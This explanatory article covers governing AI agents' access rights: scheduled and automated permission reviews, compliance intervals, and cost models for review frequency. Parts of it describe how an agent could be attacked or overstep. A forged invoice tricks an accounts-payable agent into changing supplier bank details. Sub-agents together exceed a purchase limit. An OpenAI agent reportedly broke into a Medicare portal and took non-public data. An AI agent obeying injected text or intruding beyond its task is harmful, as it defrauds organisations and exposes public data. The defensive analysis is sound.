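# Continuous Automated Governance of AI Agent Access

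## Access rights, access reviews and AI agents

Access control is the part of information security that determines which people and programs may use an organisation's systems, and what each may do. For example, a bank clerk may look up a customer's account but not raise the credit limit, and a payroll program may read salaries but not the customer database. Organisations record these rights and check them on a schedule, because jobs, projects and software change. In this check, called an *access review* or access certification, a responsible person confirms or removes each right.

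AI agents now hold access rights too. An *AI agent* is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no step-by-step instruction. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database search or a payment order. Continuous automated governance means checking an agent's rights automatically while it works, either instead of or in addition to a manager's periodic review.

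### How a system settles who may do what

An *identity* is the record a system uses to tell one user from another. It is usually an account, and its holder does not have to be human. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2022) defines an account as something that identifies "an individual or process". The international guidance ISO/IEC 27002, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022) reproduces unchanged, also counts machines, devices and services among the entities that can hold rights.

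In *authentication*, the account holder proves its identity with a *credential*, such as a password for a person. Programs more often use a key or a token, which is a string of characters that a system accepts as evidence of authority. *Authorisation* then determines what the holder may do. A *permission* is one recorded right to perform a specific operation on a specific resource, such as reading the purchase orders of one subsidiary. People who sell and run identity software also call a permission an "entitlement".

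In a hypothetical company, the accounts-payable department, which pays suppliers, runs an AI agent that has its own account. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and schedules the payment. It makes 20 tool calls a minute, or 28,800 in a day of uninterrupted work. It needs permission to read invoices, read purchase orders and schedule payments. It also has a fourth permission, to change suppliers' bank details, which the developers granted during testing so that they could set up fictitious suppliers. Nobody withdrew it when the agent went live.

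When the agent calls the payment tool, the call carries the agent's credential. A *decision point* compares the request with the recorded permissions and returns "allow" or "deny". An *enforcement point* then carries out that decision before the action takes effect, either by passing the call to the finance system or by blocking it. One program can do both jobs, but they fail in different ways. The decision point may have a wrong rule, or some route into the finance system may bypass the enforcement point. In the invented company, both components work perfectly. If the agent tried to change a supplier's account number, the decision point would find the permission on record and return "allow".

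The usual standard for what belongs in the record is *least privilege*, the principle that an account holder gets only the permissions its work requires. The fourth permission is wrong by that standard. It is also a *standing permission*, one that remains in force until someone removes it, whether or not anyone uses it. Its *exposure window*, the time from when a permission becomes wrong until nobody can use it, began the day testing ended. *Permission drift* is the growing gap between the permissions an agent holds and those its present task needs. Even one leftover permission can matter a good deal. This one lets the same account redirect a supplier's money and then send it, two tasks that companies normally split between two people.

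### One access review from start to finish

Leftover access rights were a problem before AI agents, and access reviews exist to catch them. AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.5.18*, a compliance guide, lists employees' leftover rights among the most common audit findings. For example, someone who moves from marketing to product to engineering ends up with access to everything from customer records to the production database because nobody removed their earlier rights.

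The review begins when an administrator exports a list of accounts and their permissions from each system in scope. *How can you understand and meet auditor expectations on complete user access*, a guide from the accounting firm Schneider Downs, advises starting with the highest-risk items and covering databases and operating systems as well as applications. Following that advice could change the outcome for the accounts-payable agent, because an export from the finance application would not show a right to write directly to the supplier table in the database. State agencies in Missouri must also look for inactive, idle or orphaned accounts, according to the Missouri Office of Administration's *Maintaining User Accounts*. In the export, the agent might appear as four lines under a name like "svc-ap-02", the last of which is "supplier master: modify bank data".

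Those lines then need a reviewer. For an employee, the natural choice is the line manager. An agent has no line manager, so the job falls to whoever owns the system or sponsored the agent, here perhaps the head of accounts payable. The audit firm Schellman suggests making a manager or administrator responsible for each system, while Schneider Downs suggests that a business owner and an IT owner share the work. The second arrangement suits agents better, because the head of accounts payable knows what the department does and the administrator knows what "supplier master: modify" allows.

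The reviewers now confirm or remove each line, depending on whether the permission is still needed. A reviewer who approves the whole list unread hasn't checked this, and Schneider Downs warns against such a "rubber stamp". Two common shortcuts also have drawbacks. The first is to review roles, which are named bundles of permissions, instead of single permissions. ISO 27002, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, recommends roles because they are easier to manage, but if the fourth permission is inside a role named "AP agent", the reviewer may see only the name. The second is the incremental review, which covers only what has changed since the last review. According to Canadian government guidance, in the copy at the control catalogue myctrl.tools, this may be sufficient, but a wrong permission that was approved once would not be reviewed again unless it changed.

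A decision to remove a permission has no effect until an administrator deletes the permission from the record that the decision point checks. The exposure window closes only after that deletion, when the system stops allowing the access. Schellman recommends using a ticketing system to hand out the lists and track progress.

The evidence left after an access review consists of the original export, the reviewers' names, their dated decisions, and proof that the removals took place. ISO 27002 calls for a central record of the rights granted and a record of changes to them. Under the payment-card rules, an assessor interviews the people responsible and examines the documented results. Auditors may or may not accept the same evidence from an automated check.

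### Intervals that rules fix and intervals that firms choose

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that store, process or transmit payment-card data. Requirement 7.2.4, which Microsoft quotes in its guide to the standard, obliges them to review all user accounts and related privileges, including vendors' accounts, at least once every six months. The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, expects firms to keep as close to a stated interval as they can without exceeding it. An appendix repeats the six-month interval, and WithPCI's *A3.4.1 User accounts and access privileges to in-scope system components are reviewed* shows that a firm may not substitute a method of its own design there.

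The same standard is looser for software. The text of 7.2.4 at myctrl.tools points to other requirements for application and system accounts. One of these, 7.2.5.1, requires a review "periodically", at a frequency the firm sets in a targeted risk analysis, which is a documented assessment of the risk that the requirement addresses. WithPCI's *7.2.5.1 All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges* reprints the wording and recommends a review every six months, but that interval is not part of the standard. Requirements 7.2.4 and 7.2.5.1 both became mandatory after 31 March 2025 and remain in version 4.0.1, which Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* describes as current.

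The standard separated user accounts from system accounts before the question of how to classify AI agents arose. An agent with its own account most plausibly falls under 7.2.5.1, so the firm chooses the review interval. An agent that works through an employee's login is using a user account, so the six-month limit applies. Neither rule applies to the invented company's agent unless it handles card data, which it may never do because it pays suppliers by bank transfer.

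US federal agencies work from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of controls maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control AC-2 requires a review of accounts (item j), and enhancement 7 of AC-6, the control on least privilege, requires a review of the privileges assigned to chosen roles or classes of users. Both leave the organisation to set the review interval. For AC-2, the U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025) requires monthly reviews for its high-value assets and for systems with a High impact rating, and quarterly reviews for those rated Moderate or Low. One profile of the Canadian counterpart at myctrl.tools sets a maximum interval of a month.

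Besides scheduled reviews, NIST's control requires someone to notify account managers when an account is no longer needed, when its user leaves or transfers, or when a person's need to know changes. The Department of Education allows one business day for this. It also disables accounts after 30 or 90 days without activity, depending on the system. Neither provision would help much with the accounts-payable agent, because nobody has left or changed jobs and an account that makes 20 calls a minute is never inactive, even if one of its four permissions goes unused.

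ISO 27001, the international standard for information security certification, sets no interval for access reviews. Its control A.5.18, as AuditFront quotes it, requires organisations to review access rights in line with their own policy. The accompanying guidance in ISO 27002 includes "regular reviews" and highlights job changes and privileged rights, such as those of administrators. According to ISMS.online's *Control 5.18 Access Rights*, the 2013 edition of the guidance recommended reviewing privileged rights more often than others, but the 2022 edition dropped this.

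The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US law on financial reporting by public companies, bears most directly on a system that pays suppliers. Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting as of the end of the fiscal year, according to *Auditing Standard No. 2*, a since-replaced standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of public companies. Access reviews are among the controls that support this assessment. *SOX Turns 21 and IT Controls Are Still Front and Center*, an article by the accounting firm Weaver, lists among typical failures a company that does not review access to financial applications "at appropriate intervals", a phrase that sets no specific frequency. Schellman regards a quarterly review as good practice and a yearly one as the minimum. If the invented company reviews its finance system every quarter, it does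 so by choice, taking into account what its auditors expect.

### What changes when the account holder is an agent

A reviewer has to judge whether an account needs a permission. For a conventional program, the reviewer can, at least in principle, find the answer in the code. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that the code of a conventional distributed system fixes which component calls which. An agent assembles its sequence of steps while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with material it has just read, and two routes to the same goal can require different permissions.

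They put the point formally. Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that reach goal *g* at a required quality *q*, let A(π) be the permissions that a plan π requires, and let G be the permissions available under the grant now in force. The agent should then look for

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

that is, a plan that is good enough and stays within the permissions it already has. If it finds none, the system can propose a wider grant, settle for a lesser result or ask the user. The accounts-payable agent might match an invoice within the company's own systems, or it might send the invoice to an outside text-recognition service first. Both plans may end in a correct match, but the second discloses supplier data to another firm. A reviewer who looks only at the second plan will find that it needs every permission it has, and the usage log will agree. Neither observation shows that the *task* needs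 them.

Outside text can also influence which steps the agent chooses. Suppose an invoice contains the sentence "please note our new bank details". Zhou and Zhang separate evidence from authority, so that a document may supply facts for a choice the agent is already entitled to make, but cannot by itself expand what the agent may do. In the invented company, however, the leftover permission already lets the agent edit supplier records. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction, the decision point will allow the change. Clerks fall for forged invoices too, but a clerk without the right to edit supplier records would have to persuade a colleague to make the change.

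Agents can also delegate parts of a task to other agents, each with its own identity and credentials. The group can then exceed an overall limit even when each account stays within its own. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with authority to buy one item engages two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one item. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two items. A review that checks each account separately would not detect the problem.

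Agents also differ in whose authority they use. Some act for a person with part of that person's authority, granted on stated conditions. If the grant covers all of the person's rights, an agent that sorts the finance director's email can reach whatever the director can reach, and its permissions appear in a review only as the director's. Other agents, including the accounts-payable agent, act under their own identity. This keeps their permissions and actions separate from any employee's, but such an account has no resignation date to prompt its removal. SC Media, a trade publication, describes an agent built for a three-month data migration that can keep its database access indefinitely, and managers who certify permissions they neither requested nor understand. It gives no figures on how often either happens. ISO 27002 recommends separate approval and independent ongoing oversight for non-human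 identities, but does not specify how continuous that oversight must be.

An agent can keep a permission after losing the tool that used it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish what an agent can invoke from what it is permitted to do. If the developers had only deleted the "change bank details" tool from the agent's list, its account would still have had the right to change those details, and any other tool that used the same credential to reach the finance system might have been able to do so.

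When a person or a program checks the agent's actions, the *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable actions that the check flags, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through. At 20 calls a minute, nearly all of them legitimate, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would interrupt the accounts-payable agent about once every five minutes. A single false negative could put a stranger's account number in a supplier's file.

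## Why scheduled human reviews fall behind

In the invented company, the head of accounts payable and an administrator check the agent's permissions every 90 days. Between checks, the agent works with whatever permissions it has. A quarterly check can be adequate for a clerk's account and for some agents. That depends on how long a wrong permission lasts before someone removes it, and on what the company loses in the meantime.

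### How long a wrong permission waits

If reviews take place every T days and a permission is equally likely to go wrong at any moment between two of them, the delay before the next review ranges from almost zero to almost T days and averages T/2. For quarterly reviews, the average delay is 45 days.

The accounts-payable agent makes 28,800 calls a day, or about 1.3 million in 45 days. An employee who takes 50 actions a day in the same finance system takes 2,250 in that time. The exposure window is the same for both, but the agent has 576 times as many chances to use the wrong permission. If the permission becomes wrong immediately after a review, the agent makes almost 2.6 million calls before the next review.

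These are only opportunities for harm, though. Nearly all the calls read invoices or match them to purchase orders, and the agent may never use its leftover permission to change bank details.

The average of T/2 also assumes that reviewers catch every wrong permission at the first opportunity. Let d be the probability that a review catches a given fault. On average, it then takes 1/d reviews to catch it. The first of these comes T/2 days after the fault arises, and each further one adds T days, so the mean wait is

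T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

If reviewers catch half the faults (d = 0.5), a fault under quarterly review lasts 135 days on average, three times as long as with perfect reviewers. The accounts-payable agent would make about 3.9 million calls in that time. Any delay before an administrator carries out the removal adds to the 135 days.

### What vendors have measured

The figure of 20 calls a minute is invented, and measured figures are scarce. Some of the most detailed come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which sells the models it studied. The paper covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other firms had built on its models. A Claude Code turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted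 longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026 that threshold had risen above 45 minutes, and it has fallen somewhat since.

None of these figures is a rate of calls per minute. At the invented agent's pace, a 45-second turn would contain 15 calls and a 45-minute turn 900. Anthropic also estimates that a person is involved in some way in 73 per cent of the sampled tool calls. It treats this figure as an upper limit because its model Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes misclassified calls as involving a human. Even so, many agents today work with a person who might notice a mistake long before the next access review.

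The estimate of 1.3 million calls in 45 days also assumes that the accounts-payable agent runs around the clock. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At 20 hours a week and 20 calls a minute, the agent would make about 154,000 calls in 45 days, which is still nearly 70 times the employee's 2,250 actions.

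### How carefully reviewers decide

Few researchers have studied how reviewers make their decisions. *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) draws on interviews to identify what makes access reviews hard, including the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases, such as an employee standing in for a colleague. The work was part of a larger project that included a field study of 19 security practitioners and a survey of 49, described in Jaferian's *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*.

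The team then designed a new review screen and compared it with two commercial products in a study with 340 participants. The new screen made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result ten years later, from an experiment that can also be used to estimate d. In the experiment, 102 participants, mostly students with a background in business informatics and IT security, reviewed access rights in a fictitious marketing department. Each participant judged the same 160 permissions, half of them wrong, using a one-page description of the department's teams and their work. Two of the four researchers work for Nexis, which makes the review software used in the experiment.

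Among the permissions that participants kept, the share of wrong ones fell from 50 per cent to an average of 21.6 per cent. The published averages imply that a typical participant removed about 61 of the 80 wrong permissions and about 9 of the 80 right ones. The first figure puts d at about 0.76, so a fault under quarterly review would last about 73 days.

Some participants worked with "keep" or "remove" already selected for every permission. Both defaults saved time, and participants who started from "remove" removed 77 permissions on average, compared with 68 in the group with nothing selected. But the extra removals included permissions that should have been kept as well as ones that should have been removed, and decision quality did not differ significantly between the groups.

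Conditions in the experiment were favourable, since participants had all the information they needed and no real colleague would lose access because of a mistake. They spent 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per permission. More time did not generally mean better decisions, although the six people who finished in six minutes or less did markedly worse than the rest. Two participants kept everything or removed everything.

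Reviewers in real organisations remove much less. Kern (2026), in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, describes a review campaign at a large telecommunications provider, with 71,464 decisions about 10,891 employees and 1,623 permissions. The reviewers kept the permission in 93.9 per cent of these decisions. A high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the permissions may have been right. To look for mistakes, the researchers trained a separate model on each reviewer's decisions and used these models to predict what the other reviewers should have decided in similar cases. In a subset of the data, this method flagged 33 approvals as probable mistakes, and the company's experts confirmed 30 of them.

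The 33 cases were the suspicious ones, so they show that reviewers missed wrong permissions but not how many. Baumer and colleagues asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive, and the average answer was 22.8 per cent. As a rough estimate, if that share held at the telecommunications provider and every removal there was correct, its reviewers caught at most 27 per cent of the wrong permissions. At that rate, a wrong permission would last about 290 days on average under quarterly review.

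The mean wait could be much longer. The original study of the campaign is *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, by Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021). Baumer and colleagues cite it for a removal rate of 1.2 per cent, not the 6.1 per cent that follows from Kern's figures. At 1.2 per cent, d could be no higher than about 0.05, and the mean wait would exceed four and a half years. The two rates conflict, and the specialists' 22.8 per cent is an opinion about organisations in general, so neither result deserves much confidence. Both may also be too pessimistic about new faults, because many of the wrong permissions present at any review have survived earlier ones, which suggests that they are harder to catch.

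Still, reviewers at work probably do worse than the students did. Baumer and colleagues point out that people quickly notice a wrong removal and blame only the reviewer, whereas a wrong approval goes unnoticed and everyone who approved the same permission before shares the responsibility. An agent makes this imbalance worse. If the head of accounts payable removes a permission that the agent needs, invoice processing may stop within seconds, whereas leaving one it doesn't need causes no disruption.

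Organisations have tried to make reviewers think harder. One of the specialists, who works for an insurer, told Baumer and colleagues that the company once required a written note for each permission, and that one reviewer typed question marks into every box.

### The cheapest interval

If 90 days is too long, a company can review more often, but it has to weigh the cost of each additional review against the harm that review prevents. A simple model makes this trade-off explicit.

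Let c be the cost of one review, λ (lambda) the number of faults that arise per day, and h the harm that one fault does per day while it lasts. With a review every T days, the reviews cost c/T per day. For the moment, assume that reviewers catch everything. Each fault then lasts T/2 days on average and does hT/2 of harm, so the harm per day is λhT/2. The total cost per day is

C(T) = c/T + λhT/2.

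A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

T* = √(2c / (λh)).

At this interval the company spends exactly as much on reviews as it loses through faults, and the total is √(2cλh) per day.

In the invented company, reviewing an employee's account costs $200, roughly the value of the time spent by two reviewers and an administrator. The account develops two faults per year, and each does $10 of harm per day on average. The cheapest review interval is then 85 days, so a quarterly review is close to the best the company can do.

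Now suppose harm is proportional to the number of actions, so that a fault in the agent's account does 576 times as much harm, or $5,760 per day. The interval shrinks by a factor of 24, the square root of 576, to 3.6 days. If an automated review could find the same faults for $0.20, the interval would fall to 2.7 hours.

| Account and reviewer | Cost of a review | Harm per day of one fault | Cheapest interval | Total cost per year |
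|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, human reviewers | $200 | $10 | 85 days | about $1,700 |
| Agent, human reviewers | $200 | $5,760 | 3.6 days | about $41,000 |
| Agent, automated review | $0.20 | $5,760 | 2.7 hours | about $1,300 |

If the company kept reviewing the agent every 90 days, the total cost would be about $519,000 a year, nearly all of it from harm caused by undiscovered faults. Reviewing every 3.6 days would avoid most of that cost but require about 100 human reviews a year for a single agent with four permissions.

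Human reviewers would struggle to keep up this pace across a whole organisation. The telecommunications provider's 71,464 decisions would take about 164 hours at the students' rate of eight seconds each. The company would need about 20 full-time reviewers to repeat them every day. Large organisations sometimes fail to finish one review before the next starts, according to Baumer and colleagues.

The dollar figures are invented, but the cheapest interval between reviews depends on their square root, which makes it less sensitive to errors in them. If the agent is active for only 20 hours a week, a fault does about 69 times as much harm as in the employee's account, instead of 576 times. The harm is less than an eighth of that in the table, but the cheapest interval is only about three times longer, at 10 days.

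Two other assumptions matter more. The model treats faults as arriving at a steady rate, but several may arrive together when developers release a new version of an agent. It also leaves out the cost of removing permissions that the agent needs, which can be the largest cost of an automated review. If each automated run had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly removing a permission and each mistake cost $500 in late payments, the true cost of a run would be $5.20 instead of $0.20. The cheapest interval between runs would rise from 2.7 hours to about 14.

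The assumption that reviewers catch everything is also easy to relax, at least on paper. If each review catches a fault with probability d, the mean wait of T/2 becomes T(1/d − 1/2), and the cheapest interval becomes

T* = √(c / (λh(1/d − 1/2))).

The formula gives shorter review intervals for worse reviewers. For the employee's account, d = 0.76 shortens the interval from 85 days to 67, and d = 0.05 shortens it to about two weeks.

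This is probably bad advice, because the formula treats each review as an independent chance of catching the fault. A manager who does not know what "supplier master: modify" means in January will probably not know in April either, and asking every two weeks won't help. Frequent reviews may even lower d. Baumer and colleagues, summarising Jaferian's interviews, list frequency itself among the problems, because managers do not regard reviews as part of their real job. Some organisations that only need a yearly review run one every quarter, hoping that they won't fail for lack of participation. A company with a low d should first give its reviewers better information or ask different people.

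### When the first wrong action does the damage

The model assumes that harm builds up day by day, so finding a fault sooner always reduces it. But some actions do their damage in a single call. If an agent emails a customer's medical file to the wrong person, removing its permission the same afternoon does not undo the disclosure.

To put this into the model, replace the daily harm h with a single loss L that occurs as soon as the fault arises. The total cost per day is then

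C(T) = c/T + λL.

Because the second term no longer contains the interval T, reviewing twice as often doubles the cost of reviews without preventing any losses. Minimizing the total cost would therefore mean never reviewing. At 20 calls a minute, the agent makes a call every three seconds, too fast for any schedule of reviews to fit between calls. Only a check that runs before the action takes effect helps.

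Often, however, a wrong permission lies unused for a while before something triggers the damage. The accounts-payable agent's right to change bank details does no harm until someone sends an invoice that tricks the agent into using it. In this situation reviews can still help, provided that they remove the permission before the invoice arrives. Suppose that such invoices arrive at random, at an average rate of μ (mu) per day. The probability that one arrives before the next review is

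P(T) = 1 − (1 − e^(−μT)) / (μT).

If the company receives one successful forgery every 100 days on average, the probability that one arrives before a review removes the agent's permission is 34 per cent with quarterly reviews and 3.4 per cent with weekly ones. More frequent reviews reduce the risk only by removing the permission before a forged invoice arrives. Once it has arrived, the agent needs only seconds to change the account number and schedule the payment.

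In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer, though Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. At 28,800 calls a day, that rate would still mean about 230 irreversible actions a day. The rate would presumably be higher for an accounts payable agent, because its job is to send money, while nearly half the sample was software engineering, where code is easy to restore.

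### Eighty-eight days at the Medicare portal

A company need not wait for the next review if it notices the misuse itself. It may take a long time to notice, however, as the Australian government found in 2026. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament make it possible to date the main steps. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives them in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

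- **19 June, about 4 to 5 am:** The agent gets into the portal and retrieves both public and non-public data. In the United States it was still 18 June, the date that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, gave according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).
- **12 August at the latest:** OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally, after going back over records of earlier training and evaluation runs.
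- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** The agency's security team finds the email during a daily check of that inbox.
- **15 September, 6 pm:** The agency takes the portal offline, having confirmed the vulnerability earlier that day.

The public learned of the breach on 24 September. By then Albanese had complained about OpenAI's delay, and he said the investigation would also look into why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

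The agency closed the portal 88 days after the break-in. It had received no warning for the first 83 of those days. OpenAI had known about the break-in for at least 29 days when it emailed the agency. The agency closed the portal just over four days after its staff read the email.

The delay is about as long as a quarterly review cycle, but this is a coincidence, and the case is not evidence of what an access review would have caught. According to OpenAI's email, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions through its public interface, without an account or password, so there was no permission on any list for a reviewer to remove. The dates document only a delay in detection, at an organisation whose security team works around the clock.

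### What a review certifies

Many critics of scheduled reviews sell an alternative. Axiomatics, a vendor of authorisation software, argues that even a detailed review is accurate only at the moment the manager completes it. If an employee changes roles shortly afterwards, the company may not discover the problem for months. The analyst firm KuppingerCole also describes access reviews as a "point in time" opportunity to bring permissions into line with least privilege. But it classes them as a detective control, which finds errors after they arise, and notes that a reorganisation, a job change or an incident can trigger a review, as can a scheduled date.

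A defender of the quarterly review can accept all this and still reject the comparison between 1.3 million calls and 2,250, because a review certifies permissions, not actions. The head of accounts payable decides whether the agent should be able to read purchase orders, and a yes applies to the millionth call as much as to the first. As long as the permission is narrow and neither it nor the agent's task changes, a second review a week later would produce the same answer. On this view, anyone worried about what the agent does with a permission it rightly holds needs a different control, one that looks at actions.

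The formula for the cheapest review interval gives the defender considerable support. It includes λ, the rate at which permissions go wrong, and h, the harm per day of a wrong permission, but not the number of actions. If λ is close to zero, the cheapest interval is very long, however many actions the agent takes.

The figure of 3.6 days came from the assumption that 576 times as many actions do 576 times as much harm. This is true when an agent wrongly approves refunds, because it loses money with each one. But the assumption greatly overstates the harm if the agent can wrongly read the salaries of the company's 300 employees. After 300 calls it has seen them all, and further calls disclose nothing new unless the salaries change. A daily limit on payments has a similar effect, because the agent can lose no more than the limit no matter how many calls it makes.

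The defence of scheduled reviews is weaker on stability, because a permission can become wrong while its entry in the record stays the same. If developers move invoice matching to another system, the agent keeps its permission to read purchase orders but no longer needs it. Developers may also give the agent a new tool that uses an old permission in a way no reviewer considered. An employee's job might change every few years, but developers can change an agent's tools, instructions or underlying model in an afternoon, and do it again the following week.

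For this reason λ is often higher for agents, which would justify more frequent reviews even if agents worked no faster than people. If developers change the accounts-payable agent once a week and one change in 26 leaves a wrong permission, there are two faults a year, as in the earlier example. If they change it every day and the proportion stays the same, there are 14. With a $200 review and $10 of harm per day from each fault, the cheapest review interval falls from 85 days to 32, even if the agent makes no more calls than before.

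Two more invented agents show that the number of calls can be a misleading guide to how often an agent needs review. The first makes 28,800 calls a day but can only read published price lists. Its developers hardly ever change it, so it acquires one fault every ten years, which does $5 of harm a day. The cheapest interval between reviews is about 540 days. The second makes ten calls a day, far fewer than an ordinary employee, but it can edit suppliers' bank details and its developers are still experimenting with it. It acquires six faults a year, each of which does $2,000 of harm a day, so its cheapest interval is three and a half days.

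An agent's speed alone is no reason to review its permissions more often. The interval between reviews should depend on how often the permissions change and how much harm a wrong one could do each day. A company that reviews every agent quarterly will review some much too often and others much too rarely, and it cannot tell which are which from the number of calls in the log.

Both quantities are hard to estimate, but a company has some information to work with. If reviewers eventually catch every wrong permission, the number they remove per year will, over several years, approach the number that arise per year. Payment limits and the size of the databases an agent can reach put an upper bound on much of the harm. Reviews triggered by events also help, because faults that an event reveals immediately do not have to wait for the next scheduled review. Scheduled reviews then need to be frequent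 enough only for the faults that no event reveals.

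## Automated review of standing permissions

A program can repeat an access review every few hours by comparing the permissions an agent holds with a log of the ones it has used and with a written statement of the agent's purpose. The program has only these records to rely on, so if they are incomplete or wrong, its decisions will be too.

### One pass through the loop

The review begins with a program that collects accounts, keys and connected applications from every system it can reach, and enters each agent it finds in a register. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which proposes a scheme for governing machine accounts, recommends that the register include each agent's owner, business purpose, creation date, access rights, connected systems and next review date. The purpose has to be specific enough for a program to compare with the agent's access rights. "Supports accounts payable" is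 too broad because it could justify almost any permission in the finance system. A usable entry would be "matches invoices to purchase orders, schedules payments and posts year-end accruals".

The program then collects the agent's permissions and usage logs and works through them:

```
each day, for every agent in any connected system:
    if the agent has no register entry or no current owner:
        refer the agent to the security team
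        go on to the next agent
    for every permission the agent holds:
        needed = the stated purpose calls for it
        used   = the log shows a use in the past 90 days
        if needed and used:      keep it, or narrow it to what the log shows
        if needed but not used:  refer it to the owner
        if used but not needed:  refer it to the owner and the security team
        if neither:              suspend it for 30 days, then delete it
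```

Suppose the invented company runs this loop for the first time on 1 June. The accounts-payable agent now has a fifth permission, to post accruals, which are ledger entries for costs the company has incurred but not yet been billed for. The agent uses this permission only when the company closes its books in January.

| Permission | Part of stated purpose? | Last use | Result on 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
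| Read invoices | Yes | 1 June | Keep |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | 1 June | Narrow to the two subsidiaries whose orders the agent reads |
| Schedule payments | Yes | 1 June | Keep |
| Change suppliers' bank details | No | 14 October, during testing | Suspend, then delete |
| Post year-end accruals | Yes | 5 January | Refer to the owner |

The head of accounts payable confirms the accruals permission and enters January as its next expected use. A program that checked only the log would have removed both this permission and the right to change bank details, because the agent had used neither for more than 90 days. Nobody would have noticed the mistake until the agent tried to post the accruals the following January.

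### Choosing the usage window

Suppose an agent needs a permission *r* times a day on average, at random moments, and a program removes any permission that goes unused for *W* days. The chance that a given stretch of *W* days contains no use is e^(−rW). Because the program keeps checking, it will eventually meet such a stretch, and the average time before it wrongly removes the permission is

(e^(rW) − 1) / r days.

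With a 90-day window, a permission the agent uses once a week would last more than 7,000 years, and one it uses once a month would last about 19 months. With a 30-day window, even the weekly permission would last only about 16 months.

The formula doesn't apply to year-end accruals, which follow the calendar. Any window much shorter than a year will remove the permission for them every year, and a 400-day window will keep it.

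But a long window also protects permissions that nobody needs. If the program had checked only whether permissions were used, it could not have removed the right to change bank details until 12 January, 90 days after the last test. A 400-day window would have delayed removal until November.

Running the check more often would not help, because a usage check cannot find an unused permission until the window has passed. The earlier estimate that an automated review should run every 2.7 hours does not apply here, since it assumed that the review would find the same faults as a human reviewer. A flawless quarterly review by people would take 45 days on average, half as long as the usage check. If the rough estimate of 290 days for the telecommunications provider's reviewers is close to right, the usage check is faster than they are.

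A stated purpose can shorten the wait. The day after testing ended, the full loop would have found a permission that was used, according to the log, but fell outside the stated purpose, and would have referred it to the owner. Companies can also set different windows for different permissions, with short ones for powerful rights that a busy agent would use every day and long ones for work done only at certain times of the month or year.

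Commercial tools offer less choice. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, its recommender looks back 90 days at most. Customers can have it start making recommendations after 30 or 60 days of data, but these may be less accurate. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) policy generator has the same 90-day limit, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*. A review in June with either tool would therefore miss an agent's use of a permission in early January.

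Google tries to compensate with a machine-learning model that predicts which unused permissions an account will need. The model learns which permissions customers tend to use together and which ones Google groups into roles. A similar model for finance systems might prevent the accruals permission from being removed. But if it learned from small companies, where one clerk often does everything, it might also keep the right to change bank details.

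Some agents also don't exist long enough to build a history. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that an agent instance may last for only one task. If each instance gets a new account, no account will have 90 days of logs, so the company would have to pool the logs of all instances of the same agent version.

### Removals that can be undone

Netflix automated the removal of unused permissions in its AWS accounts years before the current generation of agents. In a conference talk, McPeak, then a security engineer at the company, described a system that did this without manual work by developers. The program, *Repokid*, is open source. By default, it leaves roles younger than 90 days alone, and when an administrator schedules a removal, it waits seven days before the role becomes eligible. It also stores earlier versions of each policy, so an administrator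 can restore one with a single command. Administrators can exempt a role whose program performs occasional but necessary actions, such as year-end work, that the log may have missed.

A trial removal, such as the loop's 30-day suspension, reveals only needs that arise during the trial. If the company suspended the accruals permission in June, the agent would work normally for 30 days, and the program would then delete a permission the agent needs. The stored copy therefore has to outlast the trial, preferably by a year or more.

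Who may restore a permission also matters. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that Netflix's system reverses a removal when it detects a failure. That is convenient for an ordinary program, but risky for an agent that reads text from outsiders. Suppose a company has suspended its accounts-payable agent's right to change bank account numbers, and a forged invoice induces the agent to try to change one. The finance system refuses. If the review program treats that refusal as a failure and restores the permission, the forger can succeed by trying again. Automatic restoration is reasonable for permission to read price lists, but a person should approve restoring any permission that can redirect money.

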